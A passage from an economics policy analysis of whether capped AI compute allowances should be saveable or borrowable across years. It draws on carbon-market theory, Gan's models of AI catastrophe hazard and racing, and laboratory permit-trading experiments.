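Δ is the fee's expected advantage per year. The variance σ² measures the size of the shocks, c is how steeply the value of the last unit falls as use rises, and b is how steeply its harm increases. In the example, c is 1, and σ² is 900 if normal and busy years are equally likely, so the fee's advantage is 450 × (1 − b). If every unit does the same harm, b is zero and the advantage is 450 a year. If b is 2, the fee does worse by 450 a year, because the extra harm in busy years outweighs the extra value.

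For greenhouse gases, b is close to zero because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the atmosphere. Nobody has measured b for compute, but it could be large if the main danger comes from a great deal of training in a short time.

Carryover gives results between those of a fixed yearly cap and a fee. Fell and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a US carbon market with a tightening cap. Over the first twenty years, saving achieved more than 80% of the fee's advantage over a fixed yearly cap, worth about a billion dollars a year. Saving added little after that, as firms used up their stockpile of permits. Letting firms borrow up to four years' worth of permits made the result almost as good as the fee's. These figures depend on each tonne of carbon emissions doing nearly the same harm, so they can't show that carryover would benefit society in a compute scheme.

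Weitzman later argued, in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, that either a fee or a fixed yearly cap always does better than saving and borrowing. In a simple example, there are two years with unrelated shocks, developers know both shocks in advance, and they can save and borrow freely without interest. Saving and borrowing halve the variance of the price compared with a fixed cap, and halve the variance of yearly use compared with a fee. Their expected advantage over a fixed cap is half of Δ, so the fee is best when Δ is positive and the fixed cap is best when Δ is negative.

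This calculation keeps the government's policy fixed, whereas Pizer and Prest let the government revise it, so the two sides can reach opposite conclusions. Even with a fixed policy, a regulator that doesn't know whether b is larger than c might choose carryover with borrowing as a compromise, because in this simple case it is never the worst of the three options.

A regulator could also keep the cap but limit the price. With a price ceiling of 130 and a busy first year, it would sell 30 extra units. Unlike carryover, this works when the stockpile is empty, but total use over the two years rises to 230 unless the regulator takes 30 units back later. Hasegawa and Salant distinguish hard ceilings, where the regulator sells as many permits as buyers want, from soft ones, where it sells only a limited number. A hard ceiling would be a poor fit for a cap meant to prevent danger, because developers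 could exceed the cap by any amount if they paid enough. With a soft ceiling, the regulator could hold back some allowances each year and sell only those, giving the industry a stockpile without increasing the total.

To guarantee a price floor, the regulator must be willing to buy every allowance offered at that price. Many schemes instead set a minimum price at their auctions, which Hasegawa and Salant point out is weaker. If allowances trade at €6 and the auction minimum is €15, the auction sells nothing, but the market price doesn't jump to €15. A large stockpile could keep it low for a long time.

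### Default, exit and pressure to cancel the debt

Borrowing helps when a busy year comes before developers have saved any allowances, but it works only if they repay what they borrow. In a table of nine permit schemes that Hasegawa and Salant reproduce, only the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which never became law in the United States, explicitly allows borrowing. Others allow it in practice. Borri and colleagues explain that companies in the European market receive each year's free allowances by the end of February and don't have to account for the previous year's emissions until the end of April, so they can use the new allowances to cover them.

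Suppose a regulator issues 100 units a year, and one developer is due to receive 40 of next year's units. It borrows 30 of them for a training run this year and then goes bankrupt. The regulator cannot undo the run, but it can keep the two-year total at 200 by issuing only 70 units to the remaining developers next year. They will object that they could have had 100. If the regulator gives in, the total rises to 230.

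The regulator has less protection against default if a developer borrows more allowances than it is due in its next issue, or if the scheme auctions all its allowances and so has no free issue to reduce. Borrowing is also most attractive to developers that doubt they will survive, because they will have to return the allowances only if they survive.

A solvent developer might avoid repaying borrowed allowances by moving its work to a country outside the scheme. It could also sell its chips and transfer its staff to a new company that has no allowance debt. To prevent this, the law would have to make the buyer responsible for the debt or block the sale until the developer had settled it.

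The developers that stay may try to persuade the government to cancel the debt. After borrowing 30 units in a busy first year, the industry has only 70 for the second. Cancelling the debt would return units worth 3,450 to the industry, while the benefits of enforcing the cap would be spread across the public. All the borrowers would gain, so they would have a reason to lobby together for cancellation.

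Developers borrow more when they expect the government to cancel the debt, which makes repayment harder to enforce. If they are sure of cancellation, they borrow 60 units instead of 30 and use 160 in the first year. If the government then insists on repayment, they have only 40 units left, which puts the price at 160 in a normal year.

Savers face the opposite risk, since a government that thinks the stockpile is too large could cancel part of it. If developers expect this, they will use their allowances sooner. Hasegawa and Salant describe a related result by Biglaiser and co-authors, who found that in a model without saving or borrowing, a regulator that cannot commit to its future rules will later want to depart from the permit plan that was best at the start.

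### What interest, collateral and limits would cost

Charging interest in allowances discourages borrowing. Suppose developers must repay 1.1 units for each unit they borrow, and money earns no interest. If the first year is busy, they borrow about 23 units instead of 30 and repay about 25. The price is 137 in the first year and 125 in the second, so borrowing evens out prices less than it would without the charge. Total use falls slightly, to about 198. The Waxman-Markey bill would have charged interest on allowances borrowed from two to five years ahead but not on those from the following year. Interest does little to prevent default, because a developer that doesn't expect to repay has no reason to care about the rate.

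Collateral deals with default more directly. A developer that borrows 30 allowances at a price of 130 could deposit 3,900. If it defaults, the regulator uses the deposit to buy 30 allowances from other developers and cancels them. But if the price has risen to 160, the deposit buys only 24, so the regulator would need to require a deposit larger than the initial value of the debt. Chips would make poor collateral because they lose value quickly. Deposits also tie up money when a developer needs it for a training run, which is harder for a small company than for a large one.

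A limit on borrowing is simpler and can preserve much of the gain. If the industry can borrow only 10 units, the price is 150 in the busy first year and 110 in the second. This captures 500 of the possible gain of 900, because the first units borrowed move from the least valuable uses in the second year to the most valuable unmet uses in the first. A limit also makes any default smaller and leaves less debt to lobby about. California's carbon market in effect combines a limit with regular repayment, since companies must surrender allowances for 30% of their emissions each year and the rest every three years.

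A regulator could also let developers run short, fine them, and deduct the missing units from their next issue of allowances. Howison and Schwarz (2012), in *Risk-Neutral Pricing of Financial Instruments in Emission Markets*, call this deduction withdrawal. In the example, if the fine is 20 per unit and the first year is busy, the industry runs short by 20 units, and the price is 140 in the first year and 120 in the second. The fine keeps the first year's price from rising more than 20 above the second's. A developer that runs short still owes allowances, so withdrawal has the same default problem as any other borrowing.

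The regulator can avoid debt by issuing allowances earlier. Schennach showed that the schedule of issue during the first phase of a scheme does not affect the price, as long as the total stays the same and firms always have as many allowances as they want to use. If the regulator issued all 200 units at the start and allowed saving, the price would be 130 in both years, whichever year was busy. However, the industry could then use all 200 units in the first year if it had enough chips, and developers that did so would have a strong reason to lobby for more.

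### Hoarding and limits on holdings

The analysis so far assumes that every developer takes the allowance price as given, but a company that holds much of the stockpile can raise the price by selling less. *A Note on Market Power in an Emission Permits Market with Banking* (Liski and Montero, 2003) studies one large firm alongside many small ones. If the large firm holds the whole stockpile, the price starts higher than under competition and then rises at less than the interest rate, and the stockpile lasts longer.

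The two-year example shows why this is profitable. Suppose one company holds 60 saved units that it doesn't need, the other developers receive the usual 100 units a year, and the first year is busy. Competing holders would sell all 60 units in the first year, and the price would be 100 in both years. A single holder does better by selling 45 units in the first year at 115 and 15 in the second at 85, which earns it 6,450 instead of 6,000. The stockpile still reduces the first year's price, but by less than if all 60 units were sold that year.

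Giving the stockpile to small firms doesn't solve the problem of market power if the large firm will have permits to sell after the stockpile runs out. In Liski and Montero's analysis, the large firm then builds up its own savings and still holds them after the small firms have used theirs. It has no reason to manipulate the price in that later period if the permits it regularly receives equal the number it would use in a competitive market. A regulator could therefore reduce market power by giving a large developer no more allowances than it needs, but the regulator would have to know how many that is.

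A firm with market power may also hold more permits than it needs, in effect retiring them, as Malik (2001) finds in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*. An AI developer would have an additional motive to do this, because competitors cannot use the allowances it withholds for training. It might accept a loss on the allowances to delay a competing model.

The usual response is to limit how many saved allowances one company may hold. Suppose the limit is 20 units, so the large company holds 20 of the 60 and competing holders have the other 40. The competing holders sell everything in the busy year, while the large company sells 15 units and keeps five. The price is 105 in the busy year and 95 afterward. The limit removes two-thirds of the price increase that the single holder caused.

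The same limit would stop an honest developer from saving 30 units for a large training run, which is one of the main reasons to allow carryover. The regulator could make exceptions for runs that developers announce in advance, but a developer that wanted to hoard could announce a run and then postpone it. It could also divide its savings among subsidiaries or pay another firm to hold them. *On Pollution Permit Banking and Market Power* (Liski and Montero, 2006) finds that a large firm's market power depends on whether it trades permits for future delivery and whether other firms can see its stock. To enforce a holding limit, the regulator would therefore need to know who ultimately controls each account and what contracts they have signed for future delivery.

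## Models of how the timing of compute use affects risk

The gains in the last section went to developers and their customers. Whether moving compute between years is also safe depends on what makes compute dangerous.

Suppose a developer has an allowance of 100 units of compute a year for three years. It can use 100 units each year or, if it can get enough chips, save the first two years' allowances and use all 300 units in the third. Total use is the same, but use in the peak year is three times as large. If the developer puts half of each year's compute into its biggest training run, saving raises the size of that run from 50 units to 150.

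### Three assumptions about harm

| What harm depends on | Using 100, 100, 100 | Using 0, 0, 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Total use over the three years | 300 | 300 |
| Each year's use, squared | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| The largest single run | 50 | 150 |

Harm would depend only on total compute use if every unit carried the same small chance of an accident, whatever else the developer was doing. In that case, carryover adds no harm as long as the regulator sets the cap knowing that developers may eventually use all 300 units. If the regulator was counting on some units to expire, carryover adds to the harm by letting developers use them.

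If harm depends on the rate of compute use, the effect of timing depends on how steeply harm rises with that rate. If harm is proportional to each year's use, the total is the same whether the use is spread out or concentrated. In the table, harm is assumed to rise with the square of each year's use, so one year at 300 units does three times as much harm as three years at 100. Something like this would be true if safety testers and regulators could handle only so much new AI in a year.

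The worry about the largest run is that one very big computation will produce a model with abilities nobody has tested for. If unused allowances expire, developers that buy no extra allowances have to spread such a run over several years, and few would want to tie up the same chips for that long. With carryover, they can save their allowances and then do the whole run in a few months on newer chips.

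The table also treats a unit of compute as equally dangerous in every year. If better algorithms doubled the harm per unit each year, steady use would cause 100 + 200 + 400 = 700 units of harm, while saving all the compute for year three would cause 1,200. Carryover would then increase harm even if only the total mattered.

### Charging for early use

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that when harm depends on the rate of pollution, firms free to move permits between years will often pollute too much early and too little later. Firms discount the future, so they prefer to put off the cost of cutting pollution. For the same reason, developers in the last section's example would borrow about five units in a normal first year at 10% interest. As Hasegawa and Salant explain, if the cost of cutting pollution and the harm from a given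 amount of it stay the same over time, it is best for society to keep pollution level.

Kling and Rubin's remedy, which they call modified banking, is an exchange ratio that cancels the effect of interest. If firms discount costs at 5% a year, a permit saved for a year becomes 1.05 permits, and a firm that borrows one permit must return 1.05 a year later. In the compute example, the rate would be 10%, so a developer that borrowed one unit would owe 1.1 units next year. If the price didn't change, those 1.1 units would cost the same in today's money as one unit bought now. The developer would gain nothing by using compute earlier, so use would return to 100 units in each year.

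Tarui (2002), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for Stock Pollutants with Uncertainty*, gives a more general version of this ratio. Written with an interest rate, it is:

θ = γ + (1 + r) × D₁ / D₂

θ is the number of year-two allowances that one year-one allowance should become, and r is the interest rate. γ is the fraction of year one's pollution that is still present in year two. D₁ and D₂ are the harm that an extra unit of pollution does in each year while it is present.

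If harm comes only from the total at the end, γ is 1, D₁ is zero, and allowances should move between years one for one. If nothing persists and harm is the same in both years, θ is 1 + r, which is Kling and Rubin's ratio. Tarui wrote about pollution, but the formula can also be applied to AI. Suppose harm depends on the rate of use and better algorithms make a unit of compute twice as harmful in year two. At 10% interest, θ is then 0.55, so a saved unit should cover only 0.55 units of later compute. Whenever harm per unit grows faster than the interest rate, the regulator should discourage saving, which is the opposite of what Kling and Rubin recommend.

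Nobody has measured D₁ or D₂ for compute. Hasegawa and Salant report a similar difficulty with pollution. Leiby and Rubin, who extended modified banking to pollutants that accumulate, conceded that a regulator would need to know how harm changes over time and what it costs firms to cut pollution. A regulator that knew this much might prefer to issue the right number of permits each year and ban saving and borrowing.

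Tarui adds a reason to avoid promising a fixed total. Suppose a regulator plans to issue 200 units over two years, and tests during the first year show that new models are more dangerous than expected. With separate yearly caps, the regulator could cut the second year's issue to 60. If it has already promised the whole 200 and let developers choose the timing, it cannot make that cut. Tarui proves that saving and borrowing under a fixed total never do better than yearly caps that the regulator can update, and usually do worse.

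The proof assumes that the regulator knows firms' costs, which rules out any advantage from leaving the timing to firms. Yates and Cronshaw, whose work Hasegawa and Salant describe, assumed that firms know their costs better than the regulator does. They found that trading across time is worthwhile if, as use increases, the harm from each extra unit rises less steeply than its value falls. Weitzman's formula favours a fee under the same condition.

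A regulator can adjust the stockpile of saved allowances when it learns something new. *Regulating Stock Externalities* (Gerlagh and Heijmans, 2021) lists several models in which the regulator can shrink the stockpile or top it up. The drawback, as Tarui acknowledges, is that allowances become a risky asset.

### Danger from operating a model and from building the next one

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the timing of AI research directly, but it does not study allowances, so any conclusion about saving or borrowing them is an inference from the paper.

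In the model, a lab divides its growing compute among serving customers, capability research (work on stronger models) and safety research. It starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control. The monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance that this happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet, is

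hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is state hazard, the danger of operating a model at the current level of capability for a month. k is step hazard, the danger of each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of hazard.

Suppose a lab takes twelve months to make a capability gain that it could have made in six. Its step hazard is unchanged because the gain is the same, but its state hazard doubles because it spends twice as long operating dangerous models. Delay by itself therefore makes the lab less safe. Delay helps only if safety research produces enough knowledge in the extra time.

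Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offers them "for the sake of example". In the example, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Limiting each company's risk reduces that chance to about 40%. Gan treats the reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure is central to the results, and it comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's guesses.

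Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. At full speed, the lab in the model spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. The model also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. Gan cites lower estimates of the risk as well, including medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

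### Repeating the same path a year late

Because compute keeps growing, a lab that waits can later do the same research with a smaller share of it. Gan calls this the replay identity:

x × e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x × K(u)

K(u) is the lab's compute u months after the normal start date, G is its growth rate, τ is the delay in months, and x is the share that normally goes to capability research. A lab with 100 units a month at the normal start date normally spends half, or 50 units, on this research. A year later it has 400 units a month, so the same 50 are one eighth of its compute. A lab that starts a year late can therefore reach every milestone exactly twelve months late and have 87.5% of its compute left for other work.

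Gan uses this to test two promises a regulator might make together. The first is that the combined hazard from the leading companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month. The second is that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, since a rival would need about a year to catch up. To meet the first promise, the lab has to cut the final model's state hazard by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the lab puts all its compute into safety research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of Gan's fitted value, no plan can keep both promises.

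The plans in the table put all compute into safety research first and then replay full-speed development. Productivity is relative to the fitted value of 1.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it works | Chance of catastrophe at productivity 1 | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no delay | Fails at 1 | 75% | None |
| A year of safety work, then all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
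| A year of safety work, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% on safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The safest plan gives customers nothing for the first 30 months and, even at a productivity of 0.69, leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. These results assume that safety methods developed on early models keep working on much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge stops applying, productivity must be above the fitted value for the same plan to meet both promises.

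### What the model implies for saved allowances

At full speed, Gan's lab would use about 1,300 units of research compute in its first year and 1,730 in the following six months. Under a limit on capability research alone, with 1,300 units issued each year, the lab would use up its first year's allowances if it started immediately and would have to slow down in the second year. If it waited a year, it could carry 1,300 units forward and would never have to slow down.

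For this lab, carryover therefore removes a constraint in the last six months, when most of the danger arises. Gan's replay is safe only because the lab has spent the waiting time on safety research, but carryover gives a developer the later compute whether or not it has done that research.

What the chips do in the meantime matters a great deal. Gan values a month of delay as

value = m × A − w

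where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of operating the current model for another month. At the start of development, a month is worth 0.255 if the lab moves its research compute to safety and 0.117 if it keeps safety research at the usual level. If all the compute serves customers, the formula gives about 0.057.

A limit on capability research alone would let a developer save allowances while using its chips for safety work. Under a limit on all compute, safety work would use up those allowances. Carryover is therefore more likely to improve safety under the narrower limit, though that limit is harder to enforce.

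Gan finds that early delay is usually worth more than late delay. By month 15.9 of full-speed development, a pause with the usual safety research does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer. The AI Futures Project thinks late delay is worth more, because later AIs could help with the safety research. Gan tests this by letting safety research become three times as productive and half of early knowledge fade. The best time to begin a year's pause then moves from the start to month 9.2, but waiting until then helps only slightly, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

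A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that safety work using compute taken from customers should also come early, because it then protects more of the later development. By inference, this is a reason not to let a developer put off its required share of safety compute until December, as a yearly average would allow.

### The sudden jump and the rush before a deadline

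The main safety objection to carryover is that a developer's models may jump in capability after a period without large training runs. A developer that trains nothing large for two years gives outsiders no new models to test, but its engineers still find better algorithms, and it may still collect data. The AI Futures Project raises this problem in discussing a pause, during which companies could generate training data for later use and keep making models cheaper to run. When the developer uses its saved allowances, it may skip several levels of capability at which somebody would have noticed a problem.

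Gan's model gives some idea of the size of the jump. In the model, research speed rises only with the square root of research compute, so a developer that uses 300 units in one year advances 1.7 times as fast as it would with 100, at the same level of capability. These diminishing returns apply to the overall pace of research and don't stop the developer from spending all 300 units on a single run.

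Gan also considers a lab that pauses for a year at the start and then spends half of its larger compute on capability research to try to catch up. Its development takes about 11 months instead of 18, according to Gan's formula. Even if safety research has no effect, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points because the lab spends less time operating models at the most dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe.

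This result seems to favor carryover, but it depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, which makes a large jump exactly as dangerous as many small steps to the same place. People who worry about sudden jumps think the large jump is more dangerous, so the result can't answer their objection. Gan accepts that catching up could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

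The best reply is that without carryover, delaying a training run for safety can be much more expensive. Suppose a developer has set aside 60 allowances for a run, each priced at 130, and in December its safety team asks for two more months. If allowances expire at the end of the year, the delay could cost 7,800, because the developer would have to buy another 60 in February. It could try to sell the old allowances before they expire, but they would fetch very little if other developers also had a surplus. With carryover, the same delay would cost about 130 in forgone interest, at 10% a year.

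If allowances expire each December, a developer that waits out of caution loses whatever it has not used. Carryover removes most of this penalty for waiting, although the developer may still want to beat a competitor. It only makes it easier to wait for safety work, and the developer may just as well use the extra time to build a bigger cluster.

The objection and the reply concern different lengths of time. A developer that needs a few more months for safety tests has to carry allowances over one year-end. A developer that wants to jump to three times its normal rate has to save its entire allowance for two years. Keeping allowances valid for one extra year would allow for the safety tests and cut the largest stockpile in the example from 200 units to 100.

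### Racing as a reason to borrow

Competition gives developers a reason to use compute early, apart from interest rates. In the last section's example of two normal years, developers have no reason to borrow if there is no interest. But if each developer believes that getting ahead of its rivals in year one is worth an extra 40 for every unit it uses that year, together they borrow 20 units and use 120 in the first year and 80 in the second.

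If all the developers borrow in proportion to their size, none gets ahead. Without the lead each expected, the 20 borrowed units are worth an average of only 90 each in the first year, compared with 110 in the second. Together the developers lose 400 and use compute a fifth faster in the first year. A ban on borrowing would make all of them better off. The desire to get ahead also discourages saving, so a developer in a close race may have few allowances left to carry over.

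Two race models from 2026, both summarised by Gan, are relevant to only part of this argument. In Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors' model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety once, so they have no later year to borrow from. Fudenberg and Koh do include time, since they study how developers pace themselves in a race against a fixed safety threshold. Any conclusion about borrowing allowances drawn from these models of racing is an inference.

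*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the leader stops, the rival needs about a year to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. In this situation, some domestic limits can raise the global risk even though they make the leader's own development safer. For example, a monthly risk ceiling slows the leader late in development, so the rival can catch up when both have very capable models. A leader with saved allowances could speed up in response, which is an argument for carryover in a purely domestic scheme.

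A stockpile would be more dangerous under an agreement between the two countries. Gan assumes that both keep adding compute while they pause, so either could break out faster as time passes. The rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. If the agreement also let each country save its unused allowances, a country could resume at high speed, and inspectors would have no violation to report until it had used up its saved allowances.

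### Limits that leave developers some freedom

A regulator can allow carryover and still restrict jumps. The table shows how different limits would affect a developer that receives 100 units of compute a year, saves its first two years' allowances and wants to put as much as possible into one run in year three.

| Limit | Most it can use in year three | Largest possible run that year | Saved for later |
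|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| No run above 100 units | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| No more than 150 units a year | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Two saved allowances count as one | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Run limit and yearly limit together | 150 | 100 | 150 |

A cap on the size of each training run addresses the danger of one enormous model but still allows a developer to do three large runs at once. The cap also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. In Gan's terms, it may limit the size of each step forward, but it does not reduce the hazard of operating existing models.

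A yearly ceiling limits the rate of use. With 200 units saved and a ceiling of 150, the developer needs four years to use up its savings if it also uses each new year's allowances. The ceiling works best alongside a limit on total use. Gan similarly argues that 30 months at the monthly hazard ceiling could add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, whereas a budget for the whole period would limit that chance directly.

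The yearly ceiling can preserve most of carryover's economic value. In the last section's example, developers gained 900 by saving 30 units for a busy year. An industry-wide ceiling of 130 units would preserve all of that gain, and a ceiling of 120 would preserve 800 of it.

An industry-wide ceiling still lets one developer use far more than its usual amount in a year when others use less. A separate ceiling for each developer would prevent this, but it would constrain small developers most, because a single run takes up more of their yearly allowance. An industry-wide ceiling controls the overall rate of compute use and interferes less with individual training plans, but it needs to be combined with a limit on run size if the largest run is the main danger.

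An exchange ratio is less certain to prevent a jump in use. In the table, it cancels 100 of the developer's 200 saved units but still lets use double in year three, and a developer that badly wants a large run will save for longer. The ratio does reduce total use, and the regulator can apply it only when the stockpile is large, as the US market for nitrogen oxides did above a set threshold. A developer that carries over a few units after a delay would then lose nothing, while one that saves for a jump when everyone else is saving would lose some of its saved units.

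## Laboratory experiments with tradable permits

The theory of saving and borrowing permits assumes that traders work out what a permit will be worth later. Since the 1990s, economists have tested this assumption by paying people, mostly students, to trade permits in a laboratory. Nobody seems to have tried this with compute allowances, so the experiments below all imitate pollution markets.

### How a permit experiment works

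*Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports on 16 sessions in which groups of eight undergraduates traded permits by computer. Each student played a firm that had to account for ten units of pollution per period, either by paying to remove them or by holding permits. The cost of removal rose with each unit and differed between firms. Firms with low costs received the most permits, so they could profit by selling to the others. The experimenters issued 32 permits a period. With perfect trading and full compliance, a permit would have sold for about 90 experimental dollars, or 30 US cents.

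Each period had two rounds of trading. Between the rounds, students chose how much pollution to remove, and the computer changed the result at random by up to two units to simulate equipment working better or worse than planned. In the second round, students could buy permits to cover a shortfall or sell a surplus. They then reported their emissions to an inspector, who checked some of the reports. The instructions called permits "coupons" and never mentioned pollution. A session lasted about two hours, and students earned an average of $26.42.

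Unused permits expired at the end of each period in half the sessions, while students could keep them in the other half. Cason and Gangadharan also made each student's shock independent in some sessions, while in others all the shocks in a period pushed in the same direction or were zero. These shared shocks changed the number of permits the group needed by an average of 9.6, or 30% of the number issued.

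### Saving makes prices steadier

*Emissions Trading with Shares and Coupons when Control over Discharges is Uncertain* (Mestelman and Muller, 1997; journal version with Godby and Welland) reports an earlier experiment on saving and trade in shares, which are rights to future permits. The experiment ran every combination of saving, share trading and random shocks three times. Shocks made prices unstable when permits expired, and saving almost eliminated the instability. Share trading also steadied prices.

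Cason and Gangadharan measured how far the average price moved after each period's shock. Each extra permit the group needed raised the price by about 3 experimental dollars when permits expired, but by only 0.6 when students could save them.

In *Cost Uncertainty in Experimental Emissions Markets and Price Control*, Mihut (2016) had 144 students trade permits in 24 sessions, each with six traders and 15 periods. In every period, a shock raised everyone's costs by 30, lowered them by 30 or left them unchanged. Permits expired in some sessions, while in others students could save permits and borrow a limited number. The table gives Mihut's figures for periods 3 to 12, after the students had some practice.

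| Experiment | Measure of price variation | Permits expire | Students can move permits between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Gangadharan, independent shocks | Change after the shock | 17.56 | 6.18 |
| Cason and Gangadharan, shared shocks | Change after the shock | 27.63 | 10.50 |
| Mihut | Change from one period to the next | 67.32 | 19.11 |
| Mihut | Spread of prices within a period | 28.98 | 9.41 |

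Variation fell by between 62% and 72%. Some of that improvement may come from ending forced trades, which the simple theory leaves out. In Mihut's market, the competitive price was 48, 78 or 108, depending on the shock, so it could not change by more than 60. When permits expired, the actual change averaged 67. Students chose how much to produce before they traded, so anyone with spare permits had to sell them at whatever price they could get or lose them, and anyone short had to buy. A developer whose allowances expire in December could be in the same position, with too little time left to change its plans.

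Regulators can reduce swings in permit prices without allowing unlimited carryover by staggering expiry dates. Cason (2010), in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?*, describes an experiment that Carlson and co-authors ran in 1993 for a planned air pollution market in Southern California. When all permits expired on the same date, shocks sent prices soaring or almost to zero. The researchers then made some permits expire in June and others in December, each valid for twelve months. Prices became much steadier under the same shocks, and the regulator adopted staggered expiry dates. The evidence comes from only a few sessions, but the price differences were large.

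Suppose a compute regulator did the same, giving a developer 50 allowances that expire in December and 50 that expire in June. In December, the developer has 60 left for a training run that it has to delay until February. If it used the December allowances first, it loses ten, rather than the 60 it would lose if they all expired in December. It still could never build up two years' worth of allowances for a sudden jump in compute use.

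### Little evidence on borrowing

Mihut knew of no earlier laboratory study of borrowing, and there seem to have been few or none since. The experiment had no sessions with saving alone, so it can't show how much borrowing contributed to the steadier prices.

The borrowing limits were tight. Each student could borrow their usual issue of permits minus five, which came to zero, two or four depending on the type of firm. Firms with the highest costs, which had the most use for extra permits, could borrow none. They could benefit from borrowing only indirectly, when another student sold permits and then borrowed to replace them. Together the six students could borrow at most 12 permits, compared with an issue of 42.

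Repayment was mostly automatic, because the computer deducted borrowed permits from the next issue. Mihut also removed any student who broke the rules in more than two periods and paid them only the participation fee. Students couldn't go bankrupt, move abroad or lobby to have their debt cancelled. The experiment therefore doesn't test the main objections to letting AI developers borrow.

Mihut's averages imply that a group used about 656 permits' worth of emissions over the session, although the experimenter issued only 630. Mihut doesn't explain the difference. It may come from rule-breaking that the experiment allowed, or from permits borrowed near the end and never repaid.

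### Saving too much and too early

In Mihut's sessions with saving and borrowing, students used about 27 units per period in the first two periods, well below the 42 issued. In the last three, they used about 60 per period. They knew that the session would end after period 15 and that leftover permits would then be worthless.

Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2014), in *Price controls and banking in emissions trading*, found that prices started high and then fell when students could save permits, contrary to the simple prediction that the price of a saved permit rises at the rate of interest. Students who saved permits at the high early price would often have done better to sell them. Some of that saving was probably sensible insurance, since students who cannot borrow need a stock of permits before a shock. Saving may not be the only cause of such a fall, because average prices in Mihut's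 experiment fell from about 108 to 51 even when permits expired.

Expectations also affected prices in an experiment that Olson, Hoffman and Houser report in *An Experimental Investigation of Repeated Auctions and Secondary Market Trading*. The permits never expired, and their price followed what traders expected to get for them later, even when this differed from the value implied by the firms' costs. Traders also saved more when they were less certain about the future. A high price for compute allowances might therefore reflect developers' expectations more than any current shortage.

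Such mistakes can cancel the economic benefit of saving. Mestelman and Muller found that saving reduced efficiency, even though a computer advised students how to spread their permits over time. But Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment by Cronshaw and Brown Kruse, modelled on the US sulphur dioxide market, in which students achieved about two-thirds of the possible gains from saving. The results may differ because students might do better when they have a predictable reason to save than when they are only insuring against random shocks.

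Stranlund and colleagues also tried a price floor and ceiling. Combining these with saving produced lower initial prices and less price variation than saving alone. But saving, price controls and the combination all made emissions vary more from period to period. If the harm from compute rises steeply with the rate of use, measures that steady prices could increase the expected harm, as Stranlund and colleagues warn for some pollutants.

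### Saving and dishonest reports

Cason and Gangadharan found that letting students save permits reduced their probability of compliance by 11%. In all eight sessions with saving, average emissions exceeded the 32 units allowed, compared with only four of the eight sessions without it. The difference in emissions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Saving alone can't explain the excess, because it only moves emissions between periods.

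With carryover, students could save a permit for the next period for every unit of emissions they left unreported. Cason and Gangadharan still found the result somewhat puzzling, because students without carryover could have sold their extra permits. Timing may help explain it. Students reported their emissions after trading had closed, so those without carryover had to sell permits before underreporting, while those with carryover could decide to underreport at the last moment and keep the permits.

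Enforcement was also deliberately weak. All the students started in a group with a 30% chance of inspection and a fine of 60 per unit, so the expected fine was 18 per unit. Permits usually sold for much more than that, so lying was profitable. Students caught lying moved to a stricter group, where honesty was more profitable at most permit prices. A compute regulator with reliable meters and heavy fines might see much less cheating.

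In *An Experimental Analysis of Compliance in Dynamic Emissions Markets* (2011), Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon gave students a reason to save permits by cutting the supply halfway through the experiment. High fines for holding too few permits did little to deter cheating. A firm that under-reports its emissions appears to hold enough permits, so it escapes such a fine unless an inspector discovers the false report. For compute, this suggests that the heaviest penalties should be for falsifying the log of chip-hours.

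### Testing limits on the stockpile

Shobe, Holt and Huetteman (2014), in *Elements of emission market design*, tested the holding limits in California's carbon market and found that tight limits substantially reduced the saving of permits. *Emission Market Design*, a version of the same study, reports that this made permits harder to trade, lowered efficiency and increased price variation. A holding limit strict enough to stop one AI developer from dominating the stockpile might therefore remove much of the stability that carryover is meant to provide.

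Some regulators adjust the supply of permits instead. Holt and Shobe (2016), in *Price and quantity collars for stabilizing emission allowance prices*, compared two ways of doing this in markets with shocks to individual firms and shocks to all firms. A price collar combines a minimum auction price with a soft price ceiling. Under a quantity collar, the regulator changes the number of permits it auctions according to how many permits firms have saved (Holt and Shobe, 2015, a discussion paper on the experiment). The price collar improved efficiency and reduced price variation, but the quantity collar brought no comparable improvement.

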